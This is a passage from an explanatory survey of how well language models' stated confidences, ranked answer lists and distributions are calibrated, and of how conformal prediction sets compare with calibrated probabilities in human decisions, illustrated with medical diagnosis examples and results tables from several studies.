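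Puri and colleagues also compute the calibration error for whole lists. They use the two formulas from the previous section to turn each list's confidences into the probability that it contains a correct answer, and compare this with the share of lists that do. On single-answer questions, where the confidences are added, this tests whether the remaining probability matches how often the correct answer is missing from the list. If a list's confidences sum to 0.8, the correct answer should be missing from 20% of such lists.

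### Rewarding accurate confidences

Puri and colleagues trained models with and without the Brier penalty. The models without it still wrote confidences when prompted, but accurate confidences earned them nothing. These are the calibration errors:

| Dataset | Training | Whole list | First answer | All answers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Single answers | – | 0.34 | – |
| DDXPlus | Single answers, Brier penalty | – | 0.02 | – |
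| DDXPlus | Lists | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| DDXPlus | Lists, Brier penalty | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| HotPotQA | Single answers | – | 0.48 | – |
| HotPotQA | Single answers, Brier penalty | – | 0.13 | – |
| HotPotQA | Lists | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| HotPotQA | Lists, Brier penalty | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| MBPP | Single answers | – | 0.56 | – |
| MBPP | Single answers, Brier penalty | – | 0.53 | – |
| MBPP | Lists | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
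| MBPP | Lists, Brier penalty | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

On the medical dataset DDXPlus, the penalty cut the calibration error for whole lists from 0.13 to 0.02. On the modified HotPotQA, which has paragraphs missing, it cut the error only from 0.47 to 0.44. The same base model can learn to be less confident on these questions. When it was trained with the penalty to give single answers, its error was 0.13, compared with 0.31 for the first answer on a list. On the Python tasks in MBPP, all the models were badly calibrated, although list training with the penalty helped.

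The DDXPlus result is less impressive than an error of 0.02 makes it look. The list-trained model's first diagnosis was correct 43% of the time, so assigning 0.43 to every first diagnosis would give an average Brier score of 0.43 × 0.57 = 0.245, almost the same as the trained model's 0.24. The model's confidences reflected its overall accuracy but barely distinguished correct first diagnoses from incorrect ones. Puri and colleagues also report that higher confidences still deviated from the actual frequencies.

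### The habit of summing to one

Puri and colleagues looked into the poor result on HotPotQA and found that the model tends to make the confidences on a list sum to one. Fewer than 30% of the lists contain the correct answer, so the confidences should sum to less than 0.3 on average. The rule that withholds the format reward applies only to sums above one, so it doesn't correct this tendency.

In principle, the Brier penalty discourages confidences that sum to one when the listed answers' probabilities sum to less. Suppose the three answers on a list have probabilities of 0.19, 0.05 and 0.03, and the model writes confidences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Correct confidences would raise the average reward by (0.31² + 0.25² + 0.17²)/3, or about 0.06. But training compares only lists that the model has written. If the confidences in all 32 responses to a question sum to one, there is no list with a lower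 sum for training to reward. Puri and colleagues say that exploration during training could have corrected this but did not, and they leave better exploration to future work.

The stated confidences cannot sum to one on every list. If they did, and 27% of the lists contained the correct answer, the error would be 0.73. An error of 0.44 means that the sums averaged at most 0.27 + 0.44 = 0.71, which would still be far too high for lists that contain the correct answer 27% of the time.

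The confidences in both of the printed DDXPlus lists that include them also sum to one: 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 in the first list, and 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 in the second. They don't have to, because a DDXPlus patient can have several correct diagnoses. The confidences in the second list, for the 61-year-old man who coughs up blood, imply one correct diagnosis on average, but two of the three diagnoses were in the answer key.

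Making the confidences sum to one probably does little harm on DDXPlus, because the sum should equal the average number of correct answers per list, which seems to be close to one. The main results give 0.77 correct diagnoses per list for this model, if that figure is a count, and the calibration results support that reading. If about two of every three listed diagnoses were correct, as the appendix figures imply, confidences that sum to one would be too low by about 0.35 per answer, and the pooled error could not be 0.04.

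Fixing the sum of the confidences also makes the test of whole lists easier to pass. If three confidences sum to one and none exceeds 0.6, the formula for independent answers gives a probability between 0.70 and 0.76 that the list contains a correct answer. If most lists are like this, a low error shows mainly that somewhat more than 70% of them contain a correct diagnosis. A doctor would also want to know which lists are likely to lack one.

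### Adding "None of the above"

Lists whose confidences sum to one would be fine if one entry covered all the other possible answers. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the "None of the above" entry described in the previous section, compared three prompts. The first asked for an answer and a confidence, the second for the two best guesses with a confidence for each, and the third for a distribution that includes "None of the above" and sums to one. In each case, they scored only the answer with the highest confidence.

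Their open-ended questions came from HotPotQA, with no supporting paragraphs, and from a collection of medical cases. These are the calibration errors without any extra training:

| Model | One confidence | Two guesses | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |

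Asking for a distribution cut the error by almost half or more for every model. GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed, going from 67.2% with a single confidence to 66.9% with a distribution. The small Qwen3-4B remained badly overconfident.

The gain depends on how hard the questions are. On MedXpertQA, a very hard set of multiple-choice medical questions, GPT-4.1 was right about 40% of the time, and its error fell from 0.564 with one confidence to 0.290 with a distribution. On the easier MedQA, where it was right 94% of the time, its error rose from 0.053 to 0.073, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 0.029 to 0.096. Having to consider alternatives probably lowers a model's confidence in its top answer on all questions, which corrects overconfidence on hard ones but makes the model too unsure on easy ones.

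To see which parts of the prompt matter, Wang and colleagues removed them in turn. These are the results on the open-ended questions:

| Prompt | GPT-4.1, error | GPT-4.1, AUROC | Qwen3-4B, error | Qwen3-4B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.100 | 0.718 | 0.331 | 0.681 |
| No "None of the above" | 0.126 | 0.688 | 0.501 | 0.597 |
| No instruction to sum to one | 0.175 | 0.733 | 0.435 | 0.693 |
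| No instruction, confidences rescaled by hand | 0.125 | 0.674 | 0.302 | 0.636 |

Removing "None of the above" hurt the smaller model most, because it then had to spread all its confidence over the few answers it could produce. Rescaling the confidences by hand gave a fairly low calibration error but made them worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives its top answer 0.8 and another answer 0.6 on one question, and 0.6 and 0.1 on a second question. Dividing each confidence by the total for its question changes the top confidences to 0.57 and 0.86, which reverses their order and makes the ranking wrong if the original order was right.

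On HotPotQA, when models were less confident in their top answer, they listed more alternatives and gave "None of the above" a larger share, as they should. Before training, the pattern was irregular, and that share dropped sharply where the top confidence was between 0.3 and 0.4.

### Training, and where it fails

Wang and colleagues also trained small models with a Brier penalty on the top answer's confidence. They gave a reward of −1 to any response whose confidences did not sum to one. For Qwen3-4B, the training reduced the error on open-ended questions from 0.331 to 0.093. After the same training, the error was 0.254 with one confidence per answer and 0.153 with two guesses. A model can therefore learn good confidences much more easily from some prompts than from others, which fits the difficulty Puri and colleagues had with HotPotQA.

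Training helped less on questions that were very unlike the training questions. After training, a small Llama model had an error of 0.125 on MedQA, 0.252 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, and 0.492 on MedXpertQA, where it was right only 13% of the time. Training on HotPotQA improved the confidences on the medical cases, but training on the medical cases did not help on HotPotQA.

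Qwen3-4B solved fewer competition mathematics problems when asked for more than one answer. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench was 73.4% when asked for one answer with a confidence, 68.4% when asked for two guesses and 67.0% when asked for a distribution. Its calibration error was also higher with a distribution (0.305) than with one confidence (0.239). Wang and colleagues explain that a step in a mathematical argument is usually either right or wrong, so working through it rarely leaves several plausible answers. Training raised accuracy with a distribution to 74.0% and lowered the calibration error to 0.205, slightly better than the 0.229 that training reached with one confidence.

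An error of 0.2 is still large, and other models also have trouble with mathematics. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidences of eight open models on four sets of mathematics problems and found an average error of 0.35. Oddly, the error was about the same on a set where the models solved 76% to 89% of the problems as on one where most models solved fewer than 30%. The test may have used similar numbers of right and wrong solutions, so its errors are hard to compare with those of Wang and colleagues. The researchers also tried correcting the confidences with two other models. They counted the points in a solution where those two strongly disagreed about the next word, and lowered the confidence as the count rose. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this reduced average errors from 0.32–0.40 to about 0.15.

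### The rest of the distribution

Wang and colleagues measure calibration error only for the top answer's confidence. Suppose a model always gives 0.6 to its first answer, 0.3 to its second and 0.1 to "None of the above", and its first answer is right 60% of the time. Its calibration error is zero even if the second answer is right only 5% of the time and the correct answer is missing from the list in the remaining 35% of cases. A doctor who relied on the 0.3 to decide whether to test for the second diagnosis would be misled.

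In an appendix, Wang and colleagues score Qwen3-4B's whole distributions on multiple-choice questions with the Brier score summed over all the options, which runs from 0 to 2:

| Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.387 | 0.347 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.452 | 0.435 |
| MedXpertQA | 1.190 | 1.124 |

Giving all m options the same probability scores 1 − 1/m, which is always below 1. On MedXpertQA, the model's distributions therefore scored worse than a uniform one, both before and after training. Training improved the scores only slightly on all three sets, probably in part because the reward depended only on the top answer.

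The pooled error from Puri and colleagues includes the lower-ranked answers. It was 0.04 on DDXPlus with the Brier penalty, so the confidences for second and third diagnoses there cannot have been far from their actual accuracy on average. But pooling can hide errors that cancel. If first answers with a confidence of 0.3 are right 40% of the time and second answers with the same confidence are right 20%, the pooled error is zero when there are equal numbers of each.

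### Probabilities rebuilt from parts

A model's probabilities can sum to one and still conflict with those it gives when asked in another way. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested this on Jev, the model from the previous section that returns probabilities instead of text, and on Laya, an open model of the same kind. Each classified 2,500 questions and requests. Joy asked for the specific label directly, then for the broad category, and then for the specific label assuming each category in turn was correct. Multiplying the probabilities from the last two questions should give the same probability as the direct question.

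One input was "How far is the service line from the net in tennis?" The correct label is "distance", in the category "numeric".

| Probability | Jev | Laya |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, asked directly | 0.83 | 0.0001 |
| Numeric | 0.71 | 0.966 |
| Distance, if numeric | 1.00 | 0.984 |
| Distance, rebuilt from the two rows above | 0.71 | 0.951 |

Jev gives "distance" a higher probability than "numeric", which is inconsistent if every distance is numeric. Laya gives the wrong answer, "sport", a probability of 0.94 when asked directly, but finds the right answer with high confidence when it has to choose a broad category first.

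Such conflicts were common. Joy added up the direct probabilities within each category and compared the totals with the probabilities that the models gave the categories themselves. The average total variation distance between the two ranged from 0.22 to 0.35 for Jev on the three datasets, and from 0.42 to 0.69 for Laya. Repeating identical requests to Jev changed its direct probabilities very little, so random variation explains only a small part of the discrepancy.

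Some of the conflict comes from the wording of the labels. Jev correctly labelled "can you help me pay my electricity bill" as paying a bill, with a probability of 1.00. When asked for the broad category, it chose "utility" and gave "banking" a probability of zero, but the dataset puts bill payment under banking. The combined probability of the correct label was therefore zero. Combining probabilities from separate questions carries this risk even when each answer is reasonable by itself.

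The conflict also did not show which of the two probabilities to trust. On the 150 kinds of request in one dataset, rebuilding lowered Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% and raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%. On another dataset, rebuilding raised Laya's accuracy by nine percentage points but also increased its calibration error from 0.046 to 0.124.

Jev and Laya do not write text, so these results may not carry over to models that do. Li and colleagues also ran a simpler test, on which a text model, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse than Jev. They asked about statements and their negations, whose probabilities should sum to one. The sum's average deviation from one was 0.064 for Jev, 0.122 for the confidences that Qwen3.8-27B wrote out, and 0.293 for the probabilities read from its first token.

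These tests used separate questions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also covers related forecasts requested together in one chat, and treats coherence in that setting as a weaker requirement. A list with confidences belongs to this easier case, because the model generates each number with the earlier ones in its context.

Replacing the numbers with words would not make the probabilities fully coherent either. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) had 19 language models assign numbers from 0 to 100 to words such as "likely". The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" summed to about 96 rather than 100, and those for "probable" and "improbable" to about 91. The sums from human studies were further off, at 85 and 84.

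### Stated distributions and sampled answers

In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues (October 2025), the user asks for several responses with a probability for each, then draws one according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of asking for five jokes about coffee. It explains that human raters tend to prefer familiar text, so later training makes a model repeat its most typical responses, and that asking for a distribution avoids this. Because a joke has no correct answer, its probability is how often it should come up, not how likely it is to be correct.

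Verbalized sampling produces more varied answers than repeated sampling, but the stated probabilities may add little to that variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request to generate all the answers to simple questions. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o produced 92.8% of the answers with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Adding probabilities to the plain request lowered its share to 87.2%. With a small Llama model, the same addition raised the share from 92.4% to 93.8%.

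On the survey questions described in the previous section, Jang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between verbalized sampling and their own request for a distribution. GPT-4o's much better results on artificial tasks are weaker evidence, because the prompt for those tasks already contained the distribution.

GPT-4o failed to sample even from simple distributions. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. The average distance from the target distribution remained 0.43 or more with six rewordings of the instructions and a step-by-step sampling procedure.

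Later training makes this worse. Jang and colleagues measured OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every stage of training. The average distance from the target distributions was 0.24 after the first stage, 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. More training on ordinary text and code did not increase this distance for a Qwen model. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found that q tracks p best in models that have had only the first stage of training.

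Arabi and colleagues found that the best method without training removed only 19% of the sampling error, and that larger untrained models did no better than their small one. Their training method calculates each sample's reward by subtracting the share of the other samples with the same outcome from that outcome's target probability, then doubling the result. If tails should come up 30% of the time and makes up 10% of the other samples, a sample of tails gets a reward of 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4. Giving every sample in a group the same score would not train the model, because the algorithm uses only differences in reward within a group.

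Stating a distribution and sampling from one seem to be partly separate skills. In *BehaviorBench*, model rankings under the two methods had a correlation of only 0.51.

Stated confidences are not always more accurate than estimates based on the probabilities a model assigns to its output, though. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* added up the model's probabilities for whole phrases with the same meaning and calibrated the totals on known cases. For the two models tested, the results were more accurate than the probabilities the models wrote out. A developer with access to these phrase probabilities and some labelled cases may do better with them than with the stated confidences.

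### More recent models

Most tests of more recent models ask for one answer and one confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared about 20 models this way. The last column of the table shows the Brier score a model would get if it always stated its own overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
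| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models' confidences helped separate right answers from wrong ones, since these models' scores are well below those in the last column. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, would have scored better by giving the same confidence for every answer. A human tester had a lower calibration error than any of the models.

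Good results on one set of questions do not guarantee good results on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents that answer questions from evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its average confidence in them was 98.5%, but 82.9% were correct. When the evidence was buried, it gave 118 answers at least 90% confidence, and 81.4% of them were correct. It gave only five answers a lower confidence, and one of those was correct, so filtering by confidence would remove very few of its errors. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidences more widely.

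*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 when the models filled gaps in formal proofs. At the highest confidence level, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. A user who accepts only the most confident answers would be fairly safe with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 on this task.

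### Which conditions hold

A valid sum is the easiest of the four conditions for reading a list as a distribution, because models can learn it as an output pattern. The probability left over after the listed answers is accurate only if it is large enough to cover the unlisted ones. Models listing three answers to HotPotQA questions left too little, even after training with a Brier penalty. A "None of the above" entry can hold this leftover probability. With that entry, prompting alone brings strong models' top confidence to within about 0.1 of the actual frequency on open-ended questions, but small models need training to get that close. None of these experiments directly tests whether the correct answer is missing from the list as often as the confidence in "None of the above" implies.

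How closely each confidence matches the probability that its answer is correct depends on the task. After training with a Brier penalty, the two roughly matched on average for all three listed diagnoses on DDXPlus, and for the top answer to open-ended questions similar to those used in training. They did not match for programs, competition mathematics or medical questions that the model mostly got wrong. The experiments did not measure how often answers on a list overlap in meaning, so a user has to read the list to check that its answers are mutually exclusive.

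## What people do with each kind of set

A set or list usually goes to a person, who has to settle on one answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that tested whether conformal sets or top-K sets help people more. In its three tasks, people named the object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or decided what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Each task had three groups of 50 people, 450 in all. One group had no help, one saw a top-K set for each question, and one saw a conformal set. People who saw a set could choose an answer outside it.

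The researchers used K = 3 on all three tasks. They measured how often the model's top three answers missed the correct one on calibration questions, and used that rate as the miscoverage level α for the conformal sets. The two kinds of set therefore had similar coverage on the test questions:

| Task | Coverage, top-3 sets | Coverage, conformal sets | Average size, conformal sets | Effect size, conformal over top-3 |
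|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Names | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

The effect size is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation among people. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with top-3 sets on all three tasks, and the differences are all unlikely to be due to chance. On emotions, where the effect was smallest, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-3 sets. Compared with no help, top-3 sets clearly improved accuracy on emotions and names, but not on objects.

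Conformal sets made people clearly faster only on names. On emotions, people without help were the fastest on average, perhaps because reading a set takes time.

### Why the conformal sets helped more

Cresswell and colleagues give two explanations. Conformal sets are shorter on average, so people have fewer wrong answers to reject, and their size shows how difficult each question is for the model. The trial cannot separate the two, because the conformal sets differed from the top-3 sets in both ways.

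In a follow-up experiment on emotions, the researchers kept the model and the target coverage but used a less efficient score. The average set size rose from 2.49 to 2.77, and people's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about equally well on sets of any given size in both versions. They did best on sets with exactly one answer, and the less efficient score produced fewer of these, which may explain the drop in accuracy. In the main trial, too, conformal sets had their largest advantage on questions where they contained one answer.

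Conformal sets with one answer may also have helped because they showed people the model's top answer. Neither kind of set came with a ranking or probabilities, so someone looking at three answers could not tell which one the model ranked first. On emotions, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, more often than people were with either kind of set. Anyone with a ranked list could have matched that by always taking the first answer. The model alone was also more accurate than all three groups on names, but not on objects.

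The trial therefore shows that conformal sets beat unranked sets of three. It does not test ranked lists like those Puri and colleagues train models to write, or K = 2, which is closer to the average size of the conformal sets but would have lower coverage.

### Ranked lists with probabilities

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested a ranked list with 600 people, who each labeled 16 photographs by choosing from 1,000 labels. One group had no help, one saw the model's top answer with its probability, one saw the top ten answers with their probabilities, and one saw a conformal set with a 95% target, ranked but without probabilities. Three quarters of the photographs had strong artificial distortions, such as blur or frost, that were absent from the calibration photographs.

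The researchers divided the photographs by how hard they were for the model and by the size of their conformal sets. The table shows some of the results:

| Photographs | Average size of conformal set | Correct answer in list of ten | Correct answer in conformal set | People's accuracy, list of ten | People's accuracy, conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 100% | 90% | 65% | 74% |
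| Distorted, easy | 17 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 80% |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 60% | 90% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 20% | 90% | 30% | 51% |

On easy distorted photographs, both displays always contained the correct answer, and people did better with the list of ten. On hard distorted photographs, the list often omitted the correct answer and its probabilities were unreliable, while the conformal sets grew and contained the correct answer 90% of the time. This coverage was not guaranteed, because the distorted photographs were not exchangeable with the calibration photographs. Zhang and colleagues found coverage of about 80% in other samples of distorted images.

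In the last row, conformal sets beat lists of ten only because the lists made people much less accurate. People without help were right on 52% of those photographs, and sets of 91 answers did not improve on that. Averaged over all the distorted photographs, conformal sets led the lists by about four percentage points. Over the whole experiment, accuracy was 66% with conformal sets, 64% with lists of ten, 63% with the top answer alone and 41% without help. The lists and the conformal sets differed in both their length and their probabilities, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of one from that of the other.

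### What a set leaves out

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that it is unclear how anyone should use a conformal set, even in principle. They start from the idea that a decision can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. For example, a doctor might see features in a photograph that usually mean melanoma and act on that, when the patient actually has psoriasis. And because missing a melanoma is so harmful, testing for it can be right even when psoriasis is more likely. Experiments that count correct answers ignore that some mistakes do more harm than others.

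A better standard is the average loss of an action given what the doctor knew. If L(a, y) is the loss from action a when the correct diagnosis is y, the average loss is

Σ p(y|x) L(a, y), over the possible diagnoses y.

A doctor who knows p and the losses can work out the best action. Two doctors with different losses can use the same probabilities and reach different decisions, both correct. If a model's confidences are calibrated and the doctor has no relevant information that the model lacks, the best use of the confidences is to act as if they were true.

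A conformal set does not give the doctor enough information for this calculation, because it does not rank its members and its coverage is only an average over many patients. People can easily mistake that average for the chance that a particular set contains the right answer. In Cresswell and colleagues' emotion task, participants read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the set.

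The doctor has to estimate how likely each illness is, and Hullman and colleagues describe several ways of doing so. Suppose three illnesses, A, B and C, make up 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of all cases, and the system returns a set with B and C at 95% coverage. One doctor might treat B and C as equally likely. Another might keep the usual two-to-one ratio of B to C and scale the two to total 95%, which gives 0.63 for B, 0.32 for C and 0.05 for A. But the set is based on the patient's symptoms, which may point much more strongly to C.

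A well-informed user could do better with a record of past sets and outcomes. If the system had returned exactly this set for 300 earlier patients, of whom 90 had B, 195 had C and 15 had A, the probabilities would be 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. The doctor could then choose the action with the lowest average loss. These probabilities come from the record, not from the coverage guarantee. With ten possible illnesses there are 1,023 non-empty sets, and most would have too few past cases to be useful. A doctor who already knew exactly how symptoms relate to illnesses would learn nothing from the set.

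### One decision, with and without probabilities

Suppose a hospital sees two kinds of patient with abdominal pain equally often, and tests have ruled out everything except appendicitis and a kidney stone. The probability of appendicitis is 0.10 for the first kind and 0.40 for the second. The doctor can operate or treat for a stone. The loss is 2 for operating on a patient with a stone, 10 for treating a patient with appendicitis for a stone, and 0 for the right treatment.

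| Action | Average loss, first kind | Average loss, second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Treat for a stone | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 |

With a list of calibrated confidences, the doctor treats the first kind of patient for a stone and operates on the second, for an average loss of 1.1. With a conformal set that has a 99% target, the doctor can't tell the two kinds apart, because every patient's set contains both diagnoses. The average loss is 1.5 if the doctor operates on everyone and 2.5 if the doctor treats everyone for a stone. A record of past cases would show that 25% of these patients have appendicitis, but even with that information the doctor couldn't get the average loss below 1.5.

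The result reverses when the model is overconfident. Suppose it gives appendicitis a confidence of 0.01 for the first kind of patient and 0.05 for the second. Operating is better only when the probability of appendicitis is above 1/6, so a doctor who trusts these numbers treats everyone for a stone, with an average loss of 2.5. The conformal set still contains both diagnoses, because calibration loosens the threshold to make up for the overconfidence. A doctor who sees only the set and operates on everyone has an average loss of 1.5. Models made errors of this kind in several of the tests described in the last section.

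The hospital could also correct the confidences, using the same cases with known diagnoses that it needs to calibrate the conformal threshold. Those cases would show that when the stated confidence for appendicitis is 0.05, the actual probability is about 0.40. With corrected confidences, the average loss returns to 1.1.

A lower coverage target would make the set more useful here. With a 90% target and a large calibration set, even the overconfident model lists only kidney stone for the first kind of patient and both diagnoses for the second. A doctor who operates whenever appendicitis is in the set then has an average loss of 1.1, the same as with calibrated confidences. The size of the set now distinguishes the two kinds of patient, which it did not at 99%.

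### Who needs only a set

The doctor who operates whenever appendicitis is in the set follows the max–min rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is best. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove that this rule is the right one for a risk-averse user who wants a lower bound on the outcome for each patient. The outcome must meet that bound with probability at least 1 − α over all patients, and the average bound should be as high as possible.

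In the example with a 90% target, the floor is a loss of 0 for the first kind of patient and a loss of 2 for the second. The outcome is worse than the floor only when a patient of the first kind has appendicitis, which happens for 5% of all patients.

They prove that if users know only the sets and their marginal coverage, the max–min rule gives the best guarantee against every data source that fits that coverage, provided α is below one half. They also prove that a risk-averse user who knew p exactly could do no better than follow the max–min rule with well-chosen sets, so the right sets are as useful to this user as the full probabilities.

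The right set depends on the user's losses, and a single cutoff on p does not always produce it. Kiyani and colleagues build sets from the model's probabilities and the user's payoffs, then calibrate the sets so the coverage guarantee holds. Two doctors with different losses may therefore need different sets, while one list of calibrated confidences would serve both. Kiyani and colleagues also agree that calibrated forecasts are the right information for users who want the best average outcome.

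Hullman and colleagues accept that risk aversion may be reasonable in medicine, and also point out problems with probabilities. The data needed to calibrate a full distribution can grow exponentially with the number of possible answers, so calibrated confidences may be unavailable when there are many answers. Doctors also often have information that the model lacks. A confidence of 0.6 in appendicitis may be correct on average for patients with the same record, but it is badly wrong for a patient who mentions having had their appendix removed.

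People may also not use probabilities ideally. Some round a high probability up to certainty, and Hullman and colleagues expect such people to consider more alternatives when they see a set. UC Irvine (2025) reports that people misjudge how reliable language models' answers are, and that wording that expresses uncertainty helps them judge better. Decision theory alone therefore cannot determine whether a doctor does better with a set or with confidences, because that depends partly on how the doctor reads numbers.

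### Choosing sets for the person who reads them

The set that leads people to choose the correct answer most often may not be a conformal one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example in which three answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and an expert has to pick one answer from the set. When the first answer is correct, the expert can only guess. When the second or third is correct, the expert never confuses the two with each other but wrongly picks the first 40% of the time.

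| Set | Coverage | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| First and second | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Second and third | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A conformal method that ranks answers by probability includes an answer only if it also includes every more likely one, so it can produce only the first three sets or an empty one. The best set for accuracy omits the most likely answer, because that answer confuses the expert. A top-K list can't produce this set either, since it also starts from the most likely answer. But accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, and few hospitals would want to leave appendicitis out of the set if it were the most likely answer.

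Finding the best set is also computationally hard. De Toni and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and that even approximating the best set well is hard. They propose a faster method that adds answers one at a time, picking whichever most improves the expert's predicted accuracy. That predicted accuracy is never lower than with a conformal set based on the same ranking. The method needs data on which answers the expert tends to confuse, and the researchers tested it on simulated choices.

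Their method assumes that the expert must choose from the set, which may omit the correct answer. But they cite a large experiment by Straitouri and colleagues in which people did worse when they could choose freely. Those people missed the right answer when it was in the set more often than they found it outside the set.

### Sets from language models

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) tested sets that came from a language model in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*. Fifty people did 20 tasks each. In each task, they saw a cluttered picture for one second and estimated how many shapes of one kind it contained, giving a range of three numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, received a noisy version of the picture and gave a probability for each count, which the system turned into a prediction set. People then saw the picture again for half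 a second and could revise their range.

The system used one threshold for numbers already in the person's range and another for the rest. The first controls how often the system drops a correct answer that the person already had, and the second controls how often it fails to add one that the person missed. After each task, the system received the correct count and adjusted both thresholds. With a step size of 0.1 and a 5% limit on one kind of error, an error of that kind raises the threshold by 0.095 and a task without one lowers it by 0.005, so the changes cancel out when one task in twenty has an error.

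This method doesn't need exchangeability, which would be hard to justify when people change their behaviour in response to the sets. Over T tasks with step size η, the share of tasks with an error is at most the chosen limit plus (1 + η)/(ηT), however people behave. With η = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the extra term is 0.011. But the system needs the correct answer after every task, and a hospital may wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis or never get one.

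The sets strongly influenced people's answers. In one version of the system, people who started with the correct count abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the set included it and 35.3% when the set left it out. In another, people who had missed the correct count found it 35.8% of the time when the set included it and 6.4% when it did not. The pictures may explain part of these differences, because a picture that is hard for the model may also leave people less sure. But Noorani and colleagues assigned people to versions at random, and those whose version could leave out correct answers more often also abandoned more of them. The experiment had no top-K list for comparison.

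Showing people arguments for more than one answer can also make them rely less on a model's mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment on questions with two possible answers. A language model gave its guess, and some participants also read its arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments moved less towards the model's guess. The average shifts would take someone from 50% confidence in the guess to about 74% with both arguments and 83% without them. Participants who read both arguments were more accurate when the guess was wrong. But the experiment found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.
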